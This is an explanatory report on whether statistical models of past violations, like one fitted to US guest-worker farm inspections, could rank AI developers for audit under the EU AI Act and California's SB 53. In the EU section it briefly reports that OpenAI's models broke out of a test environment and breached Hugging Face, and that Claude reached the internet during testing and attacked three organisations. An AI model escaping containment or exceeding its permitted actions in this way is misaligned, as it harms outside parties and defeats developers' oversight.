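# Choosing which AI developers to audit from counts of past violations

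## The problem of choosing whom to audit, and the record on AI developers so far

Agencies that enforce rules on workplaces, food, tax or pollution usually have too few inspectors to check every firm. Some choose firms at random or in rotation, and some wait for complaints. Others use past inspection results to estimate how many violations each firm is likely to have, then visit the firms with the highest estimates first. Researchers have built a statistical model of this kind from US inspections of farms that employ guest workers (foreign workers on temporary visas). AI developers have recently come under new rules, and the bodies that enforce those rules are small. Whether the same method could rank AI developers depends first on what past violations there are to count.

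### The decision and its terms

An inspection is an official check of a firm or site for rule violations, and an inspection of an AI developer is usually called an audit. Suppose that N firms are subject to a body's rules and that the body can carry out K audits a year, where K is smaller than N. K is the body's audit capacity, which means little without a statement of how deep each audit goes. A targeting rule is a stated procedure that uses data about the N firms to rank them for inspection. The body then audits the first K firms on the list. Examples of targeting rules are "audit the developers with the most users" and "audit the firms with the highest predicted number of violations".

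Such predictions come from recorded violations, the breaches that an inspection found and entered in the data. A true violation is any breach that happened, known or not. If a firm has V true violations and an inspection finds each one with probability d, the expected number of recorded violations is d × V if the body inspects the firm and zero if it doesn't.

In an invented example, developer A has 10 breaches that are hard to find (d = 0.2), developer B has 3 that are easy to find (d = 0.9), and developer C has 20 but has never been audited. The expected records are 2 breaches for A, 2.7 for B and 0 for C. Auditors who followed the record would start with B and end with C, the reverse of the order they would follow if they knew the actual number of breaches.

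The firms that matter most here are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art.

### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its AI Office does this work. Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can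 now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of more capable models have more duties that they can violate. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. An official can establish that a copyright policy is missing without visiting the provider. But deciding whether a risk assessment was good enough requires expert judgement, so two auditors could reasonably record different numbers of violations for the same company.

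*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers escalate. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. If those leave questions open, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts alerts it to a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to comply, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model.

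An Article 92 evaluation is the closest the Act comes to an inspection. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. They also separate evaluation from punishment by letting the Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that could end in a fine. Once the Commission has sent a provider its preliminary findings, it must allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and if it concludes that there are no grounds for a decision, it must close the case by a formal decision. This last requirement helps anyone building a data set, because fitting a statistical model requires cases in which investigators did not establish a breach as well as cases in which they did.

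The number of firms in scope is uncertain. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). A rougher guide is the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Twenty-one companies have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, so the list undercounts the firms the law covers. It also mixes the largest developers with small companies whose models are subject only to the basic duties. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to a "small number of providers".

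Staff numbers are clearer. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher figure for the safety unit, over 40, in a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The organisation Pour Demain, in a study cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

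None of these figures gives K directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the 38 people on the safety team did only evaluations. If each evaluation took eight people six months, the team could finish about nine a year. If each took 20 people a full year, the team could finish fewer than two. With a dozen frontier developers in scope, a body that can do nine audits hardly needs a ranking, but one that can do only one or two depends on it heavily.

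So far the Commission has asked companies for information. On 1 September 2026 it announced that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, but it did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests left out some providers with which the Commission had recently been in close dialogue, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

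In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that the companies had disclosed in the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Bloomberg reported in early December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months of enforcement powers, the public record contains a few dozen requests, no completed evaluation and no finding that a provider broke the rules.

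It is also unclear whether the summer incidents were violations, because the Act exempts research activities. Stanciuc reports that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that legal experts have questioned whether the law allows this. An analyst who counted them as two violations would be deciding a legal question that the Commission has left open.

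The Commission already has something like a targeting rule. According to Christoph's summary of its guidelines, providers that have not signed the Code should expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, than signatories. This rule ranks firms by whether they have committed to the Code. It does not use past violations, and at present it could not.

### California and other US rules

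California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Probably only a handful of companies meet both thresholds.

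Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases, according to the National Law Review. A large developer risks a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement that the law forbids, or does not comply with its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

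SB 53 provides for no audits. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a July 2025 draft that would have required annual third-party audits of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The summary of the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists no such requirement. K is therefore zero under SB 53. Breaches become known when a company or an employee reports them, or when an outsider compares a company's published documents with each other.

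*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the result of such a comparison, which the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made in September 2026. In May OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it is in compliance, and it did publish assessments of these models under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework. No regulator or court has publicly ruled on the allegation.

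Even if the Midas Project is right, the number of violations is debatable. The same conduct is one violation if the breach is treated as a single continuing failure, three if each release counts separately, and twelve if each missing tier does. Counts are also hard to compare across companies, because each developer writes its own framework and SB 53 requires it to follow that framework. Two developers that behave identically can therefore have different numbers of violations because one promised more.

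The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than the Commission. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation and of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). These too are allegations. If the last one is correct, a subpoena was not enough to produce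 a complete count of incidents at a single developer.

New York has passed its own law on frontier models, the RAISE Act. The US federal government's framework for seeing models before release is voluntary, so a developer that does not join has not committed a violation in the sense used here.

### Voluntary assessment by outside organisations

Most hands-on checking of frontier developers happens by agreement, with developers commissioning evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give the main examples in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*: METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill in cyber attacks. Companies also obtain standard security certificates. Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that any of this covers how a company governs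 itself or whether it follows its own safety framework. SB 53 makes compliance with that framework enforceable.

Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view. They say most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the assessment's timing and scope and the publication of the results. They place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance.

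These assessments do not produce records of violations. An evaluator who finds that a model can carry out a cyber attack has measured a capability, and the developer may have broken no rule by building the model. The developer also chose the evaluator. A long list of outside assessments shows that a developer has agreed to a lot of testing, but it can't be used to estimate how often the developer breaks rules.

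There appears to be no published study that fits a violation-count model to AI developers. The lack of data is enough to explain this, since the EU's powers are four months old, California's law is eleven months old, and neither has yet led to a public finding of a breach after an official audit.

### What people count instead

Anyone who wants numbers on AI developers today has to use other records, each of which counts something different.

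| Record | What one entry counts | Who decides that there is an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to a regulator | An event serious enough that the law requires a report | Mostly the developer |
| Public incident databases | An event, often one that reached the news, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm | Journalists, then the database's editors |
| System cards | A model release, with the developer's own account of its tests | The developer |
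| Safety ratings | A grade for a company's policies and practices | The rating organisation |
| Trackers of voluntary commitments | A promise, marked as kept or not kept | The tracker's staff |
| Complaints and whistleblower reports | An allegation | The person who complains |

Incident reports look the most promising, since the law defines what belongs in them, but the public will not be able to link them to companies. California collects them through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services, must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Officials could use the original reports to rank developers, but outside researchers could not build or check such a ranking.

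The EU has opened its own channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The AI Office will keep what it receives confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An allegation can be a good reason to open an audit, but it should be counted separately from violations until an audit has tested it.

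Developers publish system cards under their company's name alongside new models. A reader can check these documents against written duties and note what is missing, as the Midas Project did. Of everything in the table, a count of such gaps comes closest to a count of recorded violations, because other people can repeat the check and dispute it line by line. The check covers only duties that a company fulfills through documents, and it would have missed the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment until OpenAI chose to disclose it.

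## The farm-labour model and the inspection list it would produce

Researchers fitted the farm-labour model to nearly 12,000 federal investigations of American farms between 2010 and 2020, a far longer record than anyone has for AI developers. How useful the model is to an inspector depends on what those investigations recorded and how much the researchers knew about each farm.

### Guest workers on US farms and their inspectors

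US farms hire guest workers on H-2A visas, which cover temporary or seasonal jobs. *H-2A Visa Program* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the process. An employer first applies to the Department of Labor and must show that too few US workers are available and that hiring foreign workers will not worsen local pay and conditions. The Department of Homeland Security then approves the request for workers, and the State Department issues the visas. It issued almost 310,000 in fiscal year 2023, up from about 74,000 ten years earlier.

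In *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year from workers*, Wallace (2026) reports that the programme now covers nearly 400,000 seasonal jobs and that a judge has ruled the Labor Department's recent cut to guest workers' pay illegal. If the department does not replace its wage rule by 30 December, the older, higher rates will return, and paying a wage that is lawful today could become a violation.

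Guest workers rarely complain about an employer, because a worker who loses the job also loses the right to stay in the country (Costa, Martin and Rutledge, *Federal labor standards enforcement in agriculture*, 2020, a study for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank). The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division therefore opens most H-2A investigations on its own initiative. In 2023 it had 773 investigators, who also enforce the federal minimum wage and other laws across the whole economy. They interview workers and check vehicles and housing on site visits, but only review files in office audits. According to GAO, office audits made up 60% of H-2A investigations in 2021, during the pandemic, while site visits made up 92% in 2023.

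Costa and colleagues estimate that a US farm employer has a 1.1% chance of being investigated in a given year. They divided the roughly 1,200 agricultural employers investigated each year by the 107,000 that report to state unemployment insurance agencies. They think this estimate is too high, since the US farm census counts more than 500,000 farm employers, which would put the chance at about 0.2%. Investigative capacity has shrunk since their study. Farm investigations fell from 2,431 in 2000 to 879 in 2022, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *New report finds a record-low number of federal wage and hour investigations*. Experts who spoke to Blau (2026) for *The Dramatic Rise of Farm Labor Contractors Has Led to Rampant Abuses* attributed the decline to regulators' limited capacity rather than better conditions on farms.

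Costa and colleagues report that investigators found violations of the labour laws that the division enforces in just over 70% of farm investigations between fiscal years 2005 and 2019, and five or more violations in 31%. The 5% of investigated crop farms with the most violations accounted for almost 70% of all violations found on crop farms. For farm labour contractors, which employ workers and supply them to other people's farms, the figure was 65%.

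This concentration makes targeting attractive, because a body that could pick out the worst 5% in advance would find most of the violations with a twentieth of the visits. But Costa and colleagues identified the worst 5% from the results of the investigations, so their figures set an upper limit on what a targeting rule could achieve and do not show that any rule could come close to it. Part of the concentration also reflects size. A single investigation of the poultry company Perdue Foods recorded 20,002 violations, or 7% of all agricultural violations found over the 15 years.

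The study recommends statistical analysis of enforcement data, which could make investigators' rules of thumb about likely violators more formal. The count model is an attempt at such an analysis.

### The cases and the counts

*Enhancing detection of labor violations in the agricultural sector* (Jafari, De Azevedo Drummond and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wage and Hour Division's public enforcement data, which held 175,126 cases from all industries for 2010 to 2020. A case is one investigation of one employer. The study covers the 12,041 cases in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, minus those from Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, which leaves 11,976.

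Of these cases, 2,523 (21%) had any recorded H-2A violation. Those cases had 73,781 violations in total, an average of 29 each, or 6.2 per case across all cases. Three industries accounted for about three quarters of the total: support activities for crop production (which include labour contractors), vegetable and melon farming, and fruit and tree nut farming.

Jafari and colleagues describe the violation count as the number of workers in an investigation who faced violations. But according to GAO, investigators can count either by worker or by requirement, so an employer who houses ten workers badly may receive ten violations or one. Investigators are more likely to count by worker when a violation is wilful or especially serious, and they charged most of the violations in GAO's data that way. A count of 30 could therefore mean one failure that affected 30 people, or several failures that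 each affected fewer.

The remaining 9,453 cases had no recorded H-2A violation, and the public data do not show why. An investigator may have checked for H-2A violations and found none, or may have been looking into something else, such as child labour, on a farm with no guest workers. Jafari and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, and much of their model is an attempt to deal with this problem.

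### Building the model

A count regression predicts how many times something happens from known factors. The simplest version uses the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly y violations is

Pr(Y = y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

where μ is the expected number. The variance of a Poisson count is also μ, which keeps most counts fairly close to the average. Farm violations are nothing like this. If every case had an expected count of 6.2, a Poisson model would predict about 25 cases with no violations, and the data contain 9,453. A regression can give each case its own μ, which would close some of the gap. Jafari and colleagues tested for overdispersion, meaning more variation than the Poisson allows, and found it.

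They therefore moved to the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, α, for the extra variation. The variance becomes μ + αμ², and the probability of y violations, written g(y), is

g(y) = [Γ(y + 1/α) / (Γ(y + 1) × Γ(1/α))] × [1/(1 + αμ)]^(1/α) × [αμ/(1 + αμ)]^y

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. When α is close to zero, the formula nearly matches the Poisson. When α is large, most cases have no violations and a few have a great many. With an average of 6.2 and an illustrative α of 20, 79% of cases would have zero violations, the same share as in the farm data.

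So a large number of zeros doesn't by itself call for anything more elaborate. The argument for a further step is that zeros have different causes. A structural zero occurs when a violation was impossible or nobody looked for one. On farms, this means the employer had no H-2A workers or the investigators were enforcing other laws. All other zeros come from investigations that could have recorded an H-2A violation but didn't, either because there was none or because the investigators missed it.

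A zero-inflated model gives structural zeros their own probability, Φ:

Pr(Y = 0) = Φ + (1 − Φ) × g(0)

Pr(Y = y) = (1 − Φ) × g(y), for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The expected number of recorded violations is (1 − Φ) × μ, where 1 − Φ is the chance that the case could have produced a record and μ is the expected count if it could.

The data don't show which zeros are structural. The model estimates how common structural zeros are from the number of zeros beyond what a negative binomial distribution would produce, and from the factors that tend to go with them. The estimate therefore relies on the other counts following that distribution, and could be quite wrong if they don't.

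The Labor Department has less need to guess which cases involved guest workers. GAO used the department's data to count 2,857 investigations of H-2A employers between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, and 84% of them found H-2A violations. In the public data for 2010 to 2020, 21% of all farm cases had such violations. The periods differ, but such a large gap suggests that most of the public cases with no H-2A violations had little to do with guest workers. The department could remove those cases before fitting a model.

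The last step accounts for differences between places and types of farming. Each case belongs to one of 50 states and one of 19 industries. These groupings are crossed, meaning that any industry can appear in any state. The model gives each state and each industry its own adjustment, called a random effect. A group with few cases gets an adjustment close to zero, which keeps a handful of unusual investigations from giving a small state an extreme estimate. Pulling estimates towards the average in this way is called partial pooling.

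The full model has two equations, one for the count and one for the odds of a structural zero:

log(μ) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β₉X₉ + u(industry) + u(state)

log(Φ / (1 − Φ)) = a₀ + a₁X₁ + … + a₉X₉ + w(industry) + w(state)

The Xs are nine known factors, such as a state's poverty rate. The βs and as are coefficients that the fitting procedure estimates, and the us and ws are the random effects. The same factor can raise the result of one equation and lower that of the other.

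Jafari and colleagues compared versions of the model using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower values are better. AIC equals −2 log(L) + 2k, where L measures how probable the observed data are under the model and k is the number of estimated parameters. The article prints the penalty as k, but its figures match the usual 2k.

| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 30,543.4 |
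| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 28,804.4 |
| … with state effects on the count | 28,545.2 |
| … and industry effects on the count | 28,423.6 |
| … and state effects on structural zeros | 28,031.6 |
| … and industry effects on structural zeros | 27,812.5 |

The AIC falls by 2,731 points from top to bottom, and about 2,350 of those come from adding or refining the structural-zero equation, which predicts which cases could have produced an H-2A violation. An outside researcher has to estimate this, but the Labor Department already has a list because it certifies every employer that brings in H-2A workers.

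### What the coefficients mean

The researchers put all the factors on a common scale before fitting the model, so one unit of each is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The table lists the coefficients in the final model, with a dagger beside those statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Factor | Effect on the log of the count | Effect on the log odds of a structural zero |
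|---|---|---|
| Average farm size in acres | 0.122† | −0.125 |
| Number of establishments with fewer than 20 employees | 1.369† | −0.215 |
| Labour intensity of the crop | −0.030 | −2.386† |
| Average net income per farm | −0.129 | 0.025 |
| Number of anti-trafficking task forces | −0.017 | −0.066† |
| Length of the alleged violations | 0.123 | −1.585† |
| Poverty rate | 0.253† | 1.065† |
| Fatal injury rate | −0.109 | −0.725† |
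| State minimum wage | −0.082 | −0.441† |
| Intercept | 2.407† | 2.829† |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient in the count column gives the factor that multiplies the expected count. For farm size, e^0.122 is 1.13, so the expected count is 13% higher in a state where farms are one standard deviation larger. The number of small establishments has a much stronger association, with a factor of e^1.369, or 3.9. In the other column, the same calculation gives the factor that multiplies the odds of a structural zero. One more unit of labour intensity divides those odds by about 11, which makes sense because farms that need a lot of manual work are more likely to employ guest workers.

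The coefficient for small establishments describes states that have many small farm businesses, and investigators in those states may have found their violations on large farms. The coefficient is therefore no reason to visit small farms first. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for their group is called the ecological fallacy, and an inspector could make this mistake with nearly every factor in the table.

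Jafari and colleagues stress that the coefficients are correlations and do not establish causes. A correlation can be enough to choose which farms to inspect, since the inspector doesn't need to know why violations occur, but it must also hold for farms the inspector hasn't visited yet.

### From the model to a list

The obvious way to turn the model into a targeting rule is to calculate (1 − Φ) × μ for every farm and inspect those with the highest values first. Jafari and colleagues do not publish such a list, and readers could not reconstruct it from the article because it omits the estimated effects for individual states and industries.

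In the abstract of their June 2023 preprint, Jafari and colleagues wrote that their findings "provide guidance for inspection agencies regarding how to prioritize their limited resources". In the abstract of the published 2024 article, they instead offered insights into "where H-2A violations are being detected", though in the body they still suggested that inspectors could use the results to set priorities. A calculation with the poverty coefficients shows that the newer abstract is closer to what the analysis supports. The calculation is not in the article, but anyone can repeat it from the table above.

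If every factor is average and the state and industry effects are zero, the expected count in a non-structural case is e^2.407, or 11.1. The odds of a structural zero are e^2.829, or about 17 to 1, so the chance that the case is non-structural is 0.056. The expected number of recorded violations is therefore 0.056 × 11.1 = 0.62. This is a tenth of the sample average of 6.2, because a small number of cases with very high counts raise that average.

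Now change the poverty rate by one standard deviation and keep everything else the same.

| Poverty rate | Expected count if non-structural (μ) | Chance of a non-structural case (1 − Φ) | Expected recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 8.6 | 0.146 | 1.26 |
| Average | 11.1 | 0.056 | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above average | 14.3 | 0.020 | 0.29 |

An agency that sorted states by the model's μ would inspect the poorest first, but if it sorted them by the model's expected recorded violations, it would inspect the poorest last. The article's conclusion lists poverty among the factors to consider in planning inspections, but mentions only its relationship with μ.

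The right order depends on why poor states have so many structural zeros. If their farms seldom employ guest workers, the low figure of 0.29 is a good reason for an inspector looking for H-2A violations to go elsewhere. But if investigators there have mostly been enforcing other laws, the figure reflects past priorities, and following it would repeat them. The model has a single Φ for both explanations, so it can't separate them.

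The agency could avoid the problem by ranking only employers with certified H-2A workers and checking each one for H-2A violations. Neither cause of a structural zero would then apply, and μ would be the relevant number. But μ still depends on an estimate of which past zeros were structural, so refitting the model using only past investigations of H-2A employers would be safer.

The poverty coefficients are also weak because the model has no term for the year. Certified H-2A jobs rose from about 75,000 in 2010 to 275,000 in 2020, while poverty in the United States fell for most of that decade. Costa and colleagues found H-2A violations in 11% of farm investigations over two decades but in 38% in 2019. High poverty may therefore be associated with structural zeros partly because both were more common in the early years, when fewer farms had guest workers. A ranking of states for next year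 should not depend on this overlap in timing.

The poverty data may also contain an error. Jafari and colleagues report that state poverty rates ranged from 0.9% in New Hampshire to 25.8% in North Dakota in 2012, but no US state has a poverty rate near 0.9%. The article gives the same minimum, also for New Hampshire, for the fatal injury rate, and lists North Dakota in 2012 as the maximum for both. Someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the text. But if the mistake is in the data set, the poverty coefficients measure something other than poverty.

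### Employers that the model cannot tell apart

A regulator has to choose particular employers, but the model includes almost no information about them. Labour intensity depends on the industry, and seven of the other factors have one value per state each year. The only exception is the length of the alleged violations, which the researchers calculated for each case.

The time between the start and end dates of the findings is known only after an investigation, so an agency can't use it to choose whom to inspect. With everything else average, increasing this time by one standard deviation raises the expected number of recorded violations from 0.62 to 2.8. To rank farms that nobody has inspected yet, the agency would have to leave this factor out or fill in an average, and either choice would make the predictions less accurate than the fit to past cases suggests.

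Without it, every employer in the same state and industry has the same predicted count. With 50 states and 19 industries, there are at most 950 different predictions in a year. If the 107,000 employers in Costa and colleagues' calculation were spread evenly, each combination would have about 113 employers, and 1,200 inspections would cover the top ten or eleven combinations. In practice some combinations are far larger, and one could take up all of the year's inspections. Inspectors using the model would then know to visit, say, vegetable farms in one state, but would have to choose the farms by some other method.

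The model also leaves out the employer's own history. It bases its predictions on the past violations of similar farms, so a farm with ten earlier violations and a farm with none get the same prediction if they grow the same kind of crop in the same state.

Other inspection data allow more detailed models. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* describes negative binomial models of the number of rule breaches found at inspections of dairy farms. These models include a random effect for each farm, so one farm can have persistently more breaches than another with the same characteristics. The researchers also tested herd size as a factor. The H-2A model has no equivalent of the random effect or of herd size.

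Adding an effect for each employer might not help much on American farms. Costa and colleagues studied data on roughly 17,000 farming operations, of which just over 10% had been investigated more than once, so the estimate for most employers would rest on a single visit. Among employers with repeat visits, they found no consistent pattern in the back wages owed. Investigators visited one Texas produce company nearly 120 times and found back wages owing on two occasions, the first after more than 40 visits. The evidence is limited because the authors illustrate it with a few heavily investigated firms, and back wages are not the same as violation counts. Still, it suggests that the result of a farm's last investigation may not predict the next one well.

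According to GAO, the Wage and Hour Division already targets inspections by crop, location and type of employer, and pays particular attention to labour contractors. Jafari and colleagues could not include contractor status in their model because the public data lacked enough detail. The model's industry effect for crop support partly captures it, since that industry includes contractors along with other businesses. When choosing between two employers in the same industry, the division uses more information than the model does.

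### Exposure and the size of the workforce

A farm with 500 workers has more opportunities to break the rules than a farm with five, and an investigator who counts violations by worker will record more of them for the same failure. Statisticians call the amount of activity in which violations could occur the exposure. It might be the number of workers employed or the number of weeks they worked. Count models usually allow for it by adding the logarithm of exposure, E, to the equation:

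log(μ) = log(E) + β₀ + β₁X₁ + …

Moving log(E) to the left-hand side gives log(μ/E), so the factors predict a rate, such as violations per worker. Jafari and colleagues' model has no log(E) term. If two employers treat their workers equally badly, the one with more workers has the higher expected count. Because the model doesn't include workforce size, this difference appears as an effect of other factors or as chance.

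Adjusting for exposure can reorder a list. When Jafari and colleagues mapped raw totals, Florida, California and Nevada had the most H-2A violations. After they divided by the number of H-2A workers certified in each state, Nevada still stood out, Florida and California looked moderate, and New Mexico, Kansas and Alaska moved up. They did not make this adjustment in their regression.

Whether labour contractors rank above other employers also depends on the measure. GAO's totals for 2018 to 2023 give about 43 recorded H-2A violations per investigation for contractors and about 19 for other employers, so a ranking by count puts contractors first. But between 2020 and 2023, the average approved application was for 54 jobs from contractors and 13 from other employers. Dividing violations by jobs gives roughly 0.8 for contractors and 1.5 for the rest, which reverses the order. The comparison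 is crude because the periods differ and one investigation can cover several applications.

The right measure depends on the agency's purpose. An agency that wants each visit to reach as many affected workers as possible should rank employers by the expected count, since a visit to a large employer can correct more violations. If it wants to find the employers that treat their workers worst, it should rank by the rate. It also has to consider how long inspections take, since inspecting 500 workers takes longer than inspecting five. And it would want to know how serious the violations are, which the public data do not record.

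The information needed to adjust for exposure already exists. Each H-2A application states how many jobs the employer wants to fill, and the Labor Department certified 92,051 applications between 2018 and 2023. If the department linked these applications to its investigations, it could estimate each employer's violation rate, although some certified jobs are never filled.

### Fit to past cases

All the evidence that the final model is better than its rivals comes from the 11,976 cases that the researchers used to fit it. The AIC partly allows for this, because its penalty for extra parameters makes it an approximate guide to how well a model would predict new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. Jafari and colleagues also used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and checks it on the rest, but only to help select the factors.

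The AIC measures how well a model accounts for the whole spread of counts, including the thousands of zeros, but an inspector needs to know whether the few employers at the top of the model's list are the worst ones. A model can get much better at predicting zeros without getting any better at picking the worst employers. The article doesn't compare the model's top-ranked cases with a random selection, with a simple list of the industries that had the most violations, or with the choices the Wage and Hour Division was already making.

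A researcher could easily run part of this comparison by fitting the model to the cases from 2010 to 2017, leaving out the length of the violations, then ranking the cases from 2018 to 2020 and counting the violations that investigators found in the top tenth. The result would show whether the ranking beats simpler ones among farms that investigators chose to visit, but not how well it would work among the roughly 99% of farm employers that they don't visit in a given year.

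## Field evidence on whether inspection rankings work

Researchers have tested predictive rankings on inspections of hazardous waste sites, dangerous workplaces, restaurants and water polluters, all in the United States. Most of these tests report a hit rate, the share of inspections that find the kind of violation the agency is looking for. The easiest way to estimate it is an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against past inspections left out of the fitting, as suggested above for the farm data. But this test covers only sites that someone has inspected. To learn about the rest, an agency has to run a field test, in which it sends inspectors to the places the model picks and compares what they find with the results of its usual choices.

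### Hazardous waste sites

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a field test with researchers at the University of Chicago. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) describes their model, which predicts the chance that an inspection will find a severe violation of hazardous waste rules. The model combines many decision trees, each of which sorts sites by a series of questions, such as whether a site has broken the rules in the last five years. The inputs include each site's location, industry and record under several environmental laws.

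The researchers fitted the model to data from 2000 to 2013 and used it to predict the results of inspections in 2014. The number of severe violations was 50% higher in the inspections it chose than in those the EPA chose. But the data covered only about 2% of sites, according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, a summary of the project, so the gain might not have held at the other sites.

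According to a talk abstract by Meckel, the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities that inspectors visited in the field test. In Greenstone's early figures, the hit rate was 22% for the EPA's choices and 40% for the model's. According to the project summary, the model's final advantage was 79%, compared with the 46% suggested by past data. One plausible reason for the difference is that the test on past data could only reorder sites the EPA had already picked, while in the field the model could also pick sites the agency had overlooked.

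The EPA made about 1,190 of these inspections in fiscal year 2017. Greenstone calculates that, at the early hit rates, the EPA could have used the model to find 214 more severe violators with the same number of visits, or the same number of violators with 535 fewer. The EPA (2023) reports that operating costs did not rise, and the university's E&E Lab says the agency now uses the model nationwide to help choose which hazardous waste sites to inspect.

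Part of this success comes from predicting only severe violations. Between 2020 and 2024, inspectors visited 5,499 large producers of hazardous waste and found violations at 4,661 of them, or 85%, according to an inspector general's report summarised by SEJ's *Watchdog*. When inspectors find violations at such a large share of sites, a model that predicts whether a site has any violation is of little use.

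The field test measured how many violations inspectors recorded, not whether the inspections reduced pollution. The effect on pollution is harder to establish because someone has to measure pollution separately and work out what it would have been without an inspection.

### Workplace injuries and randomly assigned inspections

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) could do both in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* because of how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) organised one of its programmes. OSHA and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and visit less than 1% of them a year. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme drew on an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next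 7,000 on a secondary list.

Many local offices had too few inspectors to cover their part of the primary list. Each of these offices entered the number of inspections it could manage into OSHA's software, which drew that many workplaces at random. Offices that finished the primary list did the same with the secondary list.

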